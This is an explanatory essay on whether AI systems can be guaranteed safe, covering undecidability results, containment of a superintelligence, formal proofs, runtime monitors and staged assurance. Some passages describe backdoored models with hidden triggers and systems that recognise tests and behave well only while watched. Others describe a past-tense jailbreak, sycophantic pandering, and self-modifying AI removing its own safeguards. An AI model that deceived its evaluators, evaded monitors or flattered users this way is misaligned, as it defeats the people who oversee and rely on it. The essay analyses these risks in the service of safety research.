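# Can AI Systems Be Guaranteed Safe? Staged Assurance and Human Benchmarks for High-Stakes Uses

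## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

AI safety assurance is the practice of finding out, and showing to others, whether an AI system is safe enough for the work people give it. It borrows heavily from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where developers must convince an outside authority that a product is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how people are gradually handing AI systems tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving on open roads, where established safety practice has relied on human oversight.

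Many researchers argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system. If they are right, developers and regulators need some other basis for deciding what to allow. Two common proposals are staged assurance and human benchmarks. Staged assurance means giving a system responsibility in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the step before. A human benchmark is a measured or legally defined level of human performance, such as the crash rate of ordinary drivers, against which evaluators compare the AI system. These may be poor substitutes for a guarantee or about as much as anyone ever gets, depending on which of at least four different promises people mean by "guarantee".

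### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers settled most of the vocabulary of safety long before neural networks steered cars. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In a lift, the obvious harm is a fall down the shaft. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. The guide's own wording, "potential source of harm", is looser. A landing door that stands open with no lift car behind it is a hazard, even if nobody ever falls.

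Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm. An open shaft in a hospital lobby, where more people pass, carries more risk than an equally deep one in a locked plant room. Good lighting in the lobby lowers the risk because people can see the shaft and stop.

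Companies often mean something broader by "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes missed sales and unexpected gains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give priority to the ISO/IEC guide for the most capable AI systems, because the main aim there is to protect human life. Under the broader definition, a firm can manage every risk to its own objectives without reducing the risk to its customers.

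ISO/IEC's order of priority for reducing a risk is to change the design, then add guards and protective devices, then give the user instructions. Design measures tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and many users never read the instructions. In many lifts, for example, the landing door has no motor and moves only when the arriving car pulls it along, which is a design measure. The lock on the door is a guard, and the sign beside it is an instruction. The risk that remains after all these measures is called residual risk, and every product has some. In lifts, it remains because couplings wear out and technicians wedge doors open.

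The lift also has an operating domain, the stated conditions (places, users, inputs, tasks) in which its makers intend it to work. It has a plate showing the maximum load and a notice to take the stairs in a fire. The domain of a driverless car might list particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. ISO/IEC ask designers to look beyond the intended use and allow for predictable misuse, such as children jumping in the lift.

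ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They call it a misunderstanding to think that a safe product protects people from all hazards. They also advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safety" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as an assurance that there is no risk.

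Judged by the parts of risk, a use is high-stakes when the harm is severe or permanent and the people exposed to it have little chance to avoid it. A film recommender's mistakes lead only to a few dull evenings. But a patient cannot tell that the software has missed a tumour, and a pedestrian may have a second or less to react to a car. Habli and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the halt to the robotaxi service of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. Scale also raises the stakes. One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, but a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

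### Four promises under one word

The strongest kind of guarantee is absolute, meaning that the system will never cause a given harm under any conditions. A single accident would refute it, and so would a convincing description of one circumstance, however odd, in which the harm would occur. No lift maker offers such a guarantee, and it is hard to say what evidence could support one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks the ways an engineer could describe the world, and at the top of the scale is a proof that holds in every possible world. A second scale ranks safety specifications, which state precisely which effects of a system are acceptable. At the top of that scale is a specification that covers everything humans might want in every context. A guarantee against all harm would need something like the top level of both scales.

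The next kind of guarantee is a proof under assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues build it from a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. For the lift, an engineer might prove that the controller never moves the car while a door is open, assuming that the door switch works and the motor responds correctly to the controller. A mistake in the proof would invalidate the guarantee. If the switch were faulty, the proof would still be valid because it assumes a working switch, but the lift could move with a door open.

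Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for that gap. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will stay within its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the controller acts ten times a second, it takes a million steps in about 28 hours, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent. The true probability may be far higher, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the proof does not establish this.

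A bound on the probability of harm limits how often harm can happen without ruling it out. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case, a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same operating domain. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving aggressively around them, the domain has changed and the bound may no longer hold. Engineers can also calculate a bound from the failure rates of a system's parts. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. The failures may not be independent, though, since a flooded lift shaft could disable both sensors at once.

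A bound of one crash per million miles is not refuted by a single crash, even a fatal one, which makes it awkward to explain to the public. Ten crashes in the first million miles would be very strong evidence against it. Such bounds and proofs under assumptions are both conditional guarantees, since each holds only if its stated assumptions about the system and the world are true.

The weakest guarantee is what engineers call a safety case, a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable. Habli and colleagues quote the British defence standard, which requires the developer to show with evidence that the system is "acceptably safe" for a specific use in a specific environment. A reviewer can refute the argument by finding a hazard the developer left out, evidence that does not support the conclusion, or a use outside the stated environment.

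This ranking is by logical strength, and a lower-ranked guarantee can be more useful. A careful argument about the real lift in the building may protect people better than a theorem about an idealised one. Bridges never came with an absolute guarantee either. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

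The ranking also clears up a dispute that is partly about words. Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a programme for conditional guarantees, and they are open about the assumptions. Someone who campaigns for that programme may agree on every fact with someone who insists that nobody can guarantee AI safety.

### What the sceptics claim

The statement that no one can fully guarantee the safety of AI runs together three claims, about computation, description and testing.

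Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that program safety is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine correctly, in finite time, for every program, whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each program that an AI assistant writes may run, and who accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. No rulebook for this gatekeeper can admit all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. The gatekeeper can catch a forbidden act by watching a program run, but no amount of watching will clear every program that would never commit one.

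The claim about description is that no model or specification covers everything that matters. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. "Harm" is also vague, and people dispute borderline cases. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish verification, which checks whether a system was built to its specification, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. A chatbot can pass verification and fail validation. For example, developers who train a chatbot to say things that users approve of may find that it has learned to pander to users' opinions, and Casper and Mindermann connect such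 behaviour with mental health crises and suicides among users. They regard the limits of specification as fundamental, even for a system that serves one person, and more so where people disagree about what they want.

No finite set of tests covers every case. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) classes safety as $\Pi_1$, logicians' label for statements of the form "for every case, this holds". A program is safe in this sense if no violation occurs for any input after any number of steps. A single bad run is enough to disprove that, but no list of good runs can prove it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues write that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

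Refuting one of these claims would not refute the other two. A checker that worked on every program would still need a specification to check against, and a perfect specification would not show that any particular system met it. All three claims count against an absolute guarantee. It is much less clear how they affect the conditional guarantees and reviewed arguments that a hospital or transport regulator would actually rely on.

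### Why learned systems are harder to assure

These claims apply to other software too. A lift controller has an imperfect specification and undergoes a finite number of tests, yet engineers routinely assure lift controllers. Machine learning makes assurance harder mainly because developers don't write the system's rules directly. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that keeps the lift still while its door is open, and a reviewer can find that line and the requirement it serves. The developer of a learned system chooses data and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers. A general-purpose model has billions or even trillions of these numbers, and no line of code that a reviewer can match to a requirement in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular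 output, and that the methods for looking inside a model rest on major simplifications and can mislead. They also write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas makers of other safety-critical products often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold.

Developers use machine learning largely because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or how a tumour appears on a scan. They train the system on an objective they can compute instead of the rule they want. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word, while its developer wants accurate and helpful answers, and the two aims only partly coincide.

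Testers also lose some of their usual shortcuts. With hand-written code, they can often see which inputs the program treats alike and test a few from each group. But a learned system may respond very differently to two requests that a person would consider the same. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which complicates testing.

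AI systems also change as developers retrain models, adjust them for new purposes and connect them to new tools, and Casper and Mindermann warn that evaluation results may depend substantially on the set-up around the model. Developers can therefore conclude little for certain about a new version from evidence about the previous one, even when the change looks harmless. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a hospital that relied on those scores to approve the new version would not have seen the problem.

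## Does mathematics rule out a general guarantee?

The sceptics' claim about computation rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. Waiting can confirm that a program stops but never that it will run forever, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

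The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program stops or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the verdict is "stops", and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any yes-or-no question about behaviour where the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, such as "Does this program ever delete a file?" According to Rice's theorem, no procedure answers such a question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

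### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

A short construction shows why deciding whether a program will behave safely is as hard as the halting problem. For any puzzle that a computer can attack by trying one candidate after another, a program can be written to search for a solution and do something forbidden once it finds one. In Pérez-Acle's version, it opens a safe. If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and never opens the safe, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

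So anyone with a checker that judged every program correctly could find out whether a puzzle has a solution without solving it. If they chose the puzzle "run this other program until it stops", the checker's verdict would show whether that program stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this in every case.

Pérez-Acle also gives a version based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The program goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, looks for two primes that add up to each number, and opens the safe if it ever fails to find them. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A student could read this program in a minute, but to certify it as safe they would have to prove the conjecture. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps. At step 1,001, the same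 kind of test caught a control program built on the false claim that every square is below one million.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the program. Turing's result means that no single method works for all programs, but it does not put this program, or any other particular one, beyond proof.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume that the overseers have a perfect definition of harm but still need a procedure that takes the AI's program and the state of the world, decides whether running the program would harm people, and lets it run only if it would not. They then construct a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans once the computation stops. No procedure can decide whether every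 computation stops, so none can judge every such program.

That result concerns all programs, but the overseers have only one program in the box. To apply the result to that program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world may contain any program for it to simulate. They conclude that predicting this one machine would mean predicting every program.

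The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed that link after the paper received wide press coverage. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise prove things about particular programs, and can write a program so that the proof is easier. An AI's designers could also build it not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, and hardly anyone concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

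CSER has the stronger argument. A machine that runs arbitrary programs can still be provably safe in a limited sense if it runs them where the forbidden operation is unavailable. The construction works only if the harmful instruction can follow the puzzle, and a designer can keep the two apart. Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal methods suit narrow jobs such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not accept such restrictions. They may be right, but that is a judgement about which machines would be useful, not a consequence of the halting problem. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

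Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in practice, overseers will at best have to accept a small but positive error rate. People already accept this kind of risk when they open an app on a phone, because nobody can prove that doing so will not set off a chain of events that ends in a missile launch. But the error rate can only be an average across programs. Pérez-Acle shows that if a checker that makes random choices were right at least two thirds of the time on every program, someone could turn it into a checker that is always right, which is impossible. Any checker that always gives a verdict will therefore be right less than two thirds of the time on some programs, however good its average.

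### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it. The checker may have faults, so someone must check the checker, and then the checker's checker. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. More effort raises the probability that the proof is correct but never makes it certain. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

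The premise that proofs can contain errors is hard to dispute. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain them, and accepts that the paper's own argument "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". But the argument applies just as well to Pythagoras' theorem and to the controller of a lift, so it isn't specific to AI. It rules out certainty, which matters little to a regulator who can accept a tiny chance of a mistake in the proof.

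### What evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that correctly sorts every program into safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle examines a question the theorem leaves open, whether evidence could identify the programs in one of the two groups. The gatekeeper now has two rulebooks, one for programs to admit and one for programs to refuse. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time, though the search for it may never end. For example, a certificate that a program opens the safe is the number of steps it takes to do so, which a machine can check by running the program for that many steps.

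A rulebook can be complete enough to refuse every program that breaks a prohibition such as "never open the safe", because every violation eventually shows up. But no rulebook can correctly admit every program that obeys the prohibition, because a complete set of certificates for those programs would solve the halting problem.

For confidentiality, neither rulebook can be complete. Suppose a program receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report whichever it received. The gatekeeper can run both cases side by side, but even after the reports have matched for a thousand lines, the next line may differ. Some leaks are easy to confirm, as when one report has a 5 where the other has a 7. Others are harder, because one run may have published a line while the other has published nothing. If the silent run never publishes anything, the difference reveals which memo the program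 received. If it is only slow, there may be no leak. The gatekeeper has no general way to tell these two cases apart.

The same goes for a requirement to respond, such as "every customer eventually gets an answer". A finite record covers only finitely many customers, so it cannot show that the program will answer them all. It cannot show a failure either, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

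Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule if and only if the rule meets one condition. A machine must be able to list finite records of behaviour such that a program meets the rule exactly when its behaviour contains one of them. "Opened the safe" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo it, but "never opened the safe" does not. People who write rules can use this result to choose requirements that evidence can confirm, such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting", where a visible act early in the run shows that the program has complied.

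For any admission rulebook that never admits an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, does harm by opening the safe. The rulebook cannot supply that certificate without admitting an unsafe program, so the search never ends and the program does no harm. Someone could add the program to the rulebook as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook would miss another program built in the same way. For the four simple certifiers that Pérez-Acle tried, each such program was fewer than 950 characters longer than the certifier.

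They are contrived, though, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps caught all the unsafe programs of four instructions but missed 30.2 percent of those with 24. At 32 steps, the miss rate for the longest programs fell to 0.2 percent, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer tests did not eliminate the errors for confidentiality. In every test from 64 to 4,096 steps, the gatekeeper wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle traced these errors to programs that publish the same endless report at different speeds in the two runs, so one copy is longer wherever the test stops.

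Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare among ordinary programs and certain among programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper. The claim about designed programs is a theorem, but the claim about ordinary programs is weaker because random strings of instructions are a poor stand-in for the code that an AI assistant writes.

### Time limits and finite machines

Real systems have deadlines, and a deadline makes every one of these questions answerable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with a dummy safe. Reading the code and answering in a second would be much better, but Pérez-Acle proves that no check that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case.

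The proof adapts Turing's halting-problem argument by adding a time limit. A program runs the gatekeeper's check on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. Any verdict reached early enough for the program to act on it within the time limit is therefore wrong. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight gatekeepers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

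Every real computer also has finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so after that many steps it must have either stopped or begun to repeat itself. In principle, then, someone could determine whether it is safe by watching it for that long. But with only 300 bits, the number of steps would exceed the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

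Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, treat finiteness as a design goal. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. If the input has L bits, a checker can test all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, though checking them all is usually infeasible. For a twelve-character (96-bit) input, a checker testing a billion inputs a second would need about 2.5 trillion years.

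Even this may not hold when a model runs in a loop. An AI agent typically runs a language model repeatedly, planning and acting until the model signals that it has finished, which may never happen. Developers already limit the number of steps in a single answer, and Melo and colleagues propose a similar limit for the whole agent. They claim that a system's other properties also become decidable once it is sure to stop, but this is true only if its inputs are limited too. For example, suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it is not. The program stops on every input, but proving that it never opens the safe would again require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

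Their best idea avoids the exhaustive check. A judge, which is itself a program that always stops, inspects each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a fallback that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to verify the network inside it. But this requires an acceptable fallback for every situation. A chatbot can always decline to answer, but a car at speed may have no harmless option. The guarantee is also only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

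A gatekeeper can likewise guarantee a good deal if it doesn't try to judge every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but need not. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Some gatekeepers already work this way. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of the Linux operating system, admits only extension programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the gatekeeper can check.

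How limiting such caution is depends on the rule and the method. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a small test language. Methods that never guess settled the safety of 98.2 percent of them without error, but for confidentiality they settled only 42.6 percent of the programs whose status was known. A cruder method, which admits only programs with no forbidden instruction, admitted a rapidly shrinking share of the safe programs as program size grew. On toy machines, it admitted 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3 percent with five.

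### Systems that rewrite themselves

All of this assumes that the program stays the same after the check. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that modify themselves and draws the much broader conclusion that no AI can be both truly general and verifiably safe forever.

The argument starts with an update rule that turns each version of a system into the next. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita also counts a program that never answers as unsafe, and assumes that it stays unsafe after the update. No procedure can therefore tell, for every program, whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property "keeps its safety status" instead of "is safe", and the proof is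 sound.

Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even for a system already known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, unless the system has stopped changing, but an example from the same paper refutes this. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at its first update, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether a system known to be safe will remain so. The theorem does hold in the example, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe to begin with.

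A system can also keep changing and stay provably safe. If the same judge checks every version's outputs before release, and no update can alter the judge, the system could improve for years and run any computation without releasing an output that the judge rejects. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict updates to a fixed set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. This is a large concession, because the main conclusion then holds only if "general" means free to make any change, including removing one's own safeguards. It is hard to see why an AI would need that freedom in order to do everything a person can do.

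A similar gap weakens the paper's reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive check can settle whether one fixed, finite machine is safe, but replies that no procedure can certify a property across finite machines of every possible size. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But a regulator approves a particular machine, or at most a finite list of machines up to some size.

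Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. The proof assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, but developers don't have to build supervisors that do. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and concludes that no AI system can count as safety-critical engineering, partly because checking an AI's behaviour is intractable in the worst case. But many systems could still be easy to check even if the worst case is intractable.

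The paper's point about timing still holds. A certificate for one version does not cover the next, so a system that starts work before the new check is complete runs uncertified until then. Operators can prevent this by halting the system after each change until the check is done, though Gumbau Mezquita notes that this causes delay.

### What the theorems exclude

For any behaviour that some programs show and others don't, the theorems rule out a checker that accepts every program, always reaches a verdict, is always right, and covers everything the program might ever do. If engineers drop any one of these requirements, the impossibility proof no longer applies. They can restrict programmers to a language that is easy to check, reject any program they cannot prove safe, tolerate some errors, or check only a limited running time. In the last case, the theorems still rule out a checker that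 is always right and always much faster than running the program.

A transport regulator therefore cannot guarantee a correct verdict on every program that anyone submits, but it could require each developer to supply a proof and reject any system without a valid one. No theorem discussed here prevents a developer from proving that a particular braking controller never exceeds a stated delay, given stated assumptions about the car.

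## What can formal proof guarantee in practice?

A proof that a braking controller reacts within a tenth of a second does not show that the car is safe, because tyres can skid and pedestrians can step off kerbs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to account for such conditions mathematically too. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a conditional guarantee that covers what happens to people as well as what the software does.

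### What counts as guaranteed safe

Formal proofs about software usually relate its inputs to its outputs. For example, a proof might show that a controller sends the command to brake when the sensor reads 20 metres. A rule against injuring people concerns what happens after the command, so proving that a system follows it requires a model of how commands lead to outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions in their definition. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. This last condition is probably the hardest to meet. For example, a specification about injuries from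 a delivery robot needs a world model that includes people tripping over the robot in the dark.

They grade world models from 0 to 5. A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect is level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of its passengers. An accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to inspect, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and having the verifier check each possibility. A pedestrian at the kerb may stand still, walk or run, and the proof has to hold in all three cases.

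Verifiers are also rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 8 is a search in which the amount left to cover is known at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee, which excludes standard test suites and automated attack tools. Their definition uses the word "guarantee" loosely, because it also allows an estimate that is certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit.

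They give several reasons why a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and cryptography can make it very hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Attackers may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A deceptive system could recognise the test and behave well until it is over. These are good reasons not to rely on tests alone, but they do not show that proofs can provide the missing assurance, since proofs also rest on assumptions about the world. The advantage of a world model is that those assumptions are written down, so other people can challenge them.

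### A car that can always stop

Suppose a car is driving along a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. The specification is that the car never drives into it. The world model is school physics, in which a car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is about 28.6 metres.

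The controller checks the gap every T seconds, and between checks the car may accelerate at a rate of up to A. By the next check it may have travelled vT + ½AT² and reached a speed of v + AT, and it must still be able to stop from there. The distance sensor may also be wrong by up to e. The car may therefore drive as it likes until the next check only if the measured gap is at least

e + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b)

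and otherwise it must brake as hard as it can. With a check every 0.1 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second per second and a sensor error of up to 1 metre, the threshold at 72 km/h is about 32.5 metres.

The proof shows that if the true gap is at least the stopping distance at one check, it will be at the next check too. If the measured gap meets the threshold, the formula ensures this. If the measured gap is below the threshold, the car brakes, and every metre it travels shortens both the gap and the stopping distance by a metre. The same reasoning applies from each check to the next, so the car can still stop in time at every later check. A verifier could confirm this argument in moments.

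The guarantee depends on the values the engineer put into the formula. The braking rate of 7 suits good tyres on a dry road. If rain halves it, a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment hits the obstacle at about 52 km/h. The proof is still correct, but its world model does not describe a wet road. The engineer could assume the worst and set the rate to 1, which is about right for ice, but the car would then need more than 200 metres of clear road at 72 km/h and would be useless in a town.

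If the sensor overestimates the gap by 5 metres instead of 1, the same last-moment braking ends in a collision at about 27 km/h. If the sensor doesn't detect the obstacle, the car does not brake.

The model also assumes that the obstacle stands still and was there all along. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, no controller can stop in time a car that needs 28.6 metres. The engineer can make the car drive more slowly wherever children might appear, or weaken the specification so that it covers only obstacles that were in view beyond the stopping distance. When the car is following another, the engineer can count the leading car's braking distance as extra room to stop. This assumes that the leading car cannot stop any faster, which is false if it hits a parked lorry. Engineers can use mathematics to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to decide which risks the public should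 bear.

### Overruling a learned driver

The proof does not depend on how the car drives while the gap is large. A neural network that nobody understands could choose the speed, as long as a simple monitor can take over and brake. Dalrymple and colleagues design their programme to allow this. It does not restrict how developers produce the AI system or require that anyone can interpret it, provided the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

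Engineers call one version of this arrangement a simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives the car while a simple one stands by. The advanced controller need not be safe by itself, as long as it keeps the car in a state from which the simple one can still bring it to safety. A monitor can check this a step or two ahead. The stopping rule also provides the harmless fallback that Melo and colleagues' judge lacked for a car at speed, because the car brakes early enough for braking to work.

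A monitor can also check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving system with such monitors, which switch to a backup if they predict trouble. The system follows a full set of formal rules in the scenarios its designers have modelled and a smaller core set outside them. In the stopping example, a monitor might measure how much the wheels slip and raise the threshold when the road gets wet. This works for rain, which usually gives some warning, but less well for a single patch of ice, which the car may detect only by braking on it.

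Such monitors make a conditional guarantee more valuable because they check whether its conditions hold. Some critics argue that anyone who needs a monitor doesn't have a real guarantee. That is a fair objection to the name "guaranteed safe AI", but it is not a reason to leave the monitors out.

### Proofs about neural networks

The monitor still needs a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. In many designs a neural network picks out objects in the camera image, so part of the safety argument still depends on a learned system. Researchers can usually prove only that such a network is robust around a given input. For example, they can prove that one photograph the network labels "pedestrian" will keep that label as long as no pixel changes by more than 1 percent.

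A fast method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every unit in the first layer has a lowest and a highest possible output, and these ranges become the inputs to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the proof is complete. But the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. If a network subtracts that pixel from itself, the result is always 0, yet the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate can grow from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything, even if the network is robust.

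An exact method instead works through cases. In one common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the checker assumes which units are passing their input on, the rest is simple algebra, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ cases. Good checkers rule out most cases early. Even so, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

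Some theorists had gone further and derived exponential lower limits on the running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve a standard logic puzzle. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so those limits are no longer supported. The problem is still NP-hard, because that result does not depend on the hypothesis. Checkers that are faster in the worst case may now be possible, but the refutation does not make any large network easy to check. Even some of the strongest advocates of formal proof doubt these methods will be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

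Besides being difficult to extend to larger networks, a robustness proof covers only one photograph and its near copies. If the pedestrian takes one more step, many pixels change by far more than 1 percent, so the proof no longer applies. Nor does it show that the original label was right. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

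Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole vehicle instead, since "do not hit anything" is easier to write down than a definition of correct object detection. But the proof then has to assume something about the detector, such as the 1-metre limit on sensor error, and evidence for that limit has to come from trials on real roads.

### Software proofs become cheap

Ordinary software suits proof much better, because programming languages and processors have exact rules. For a long time the obstacle was labour. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core that engineers proved correct against its specification. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of program. Langley also describes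 how galling it is to work on a proof for hours and then realise that the statement is false.

Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy checking program will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody needs to read the proof either. Langley notes that once the statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists.

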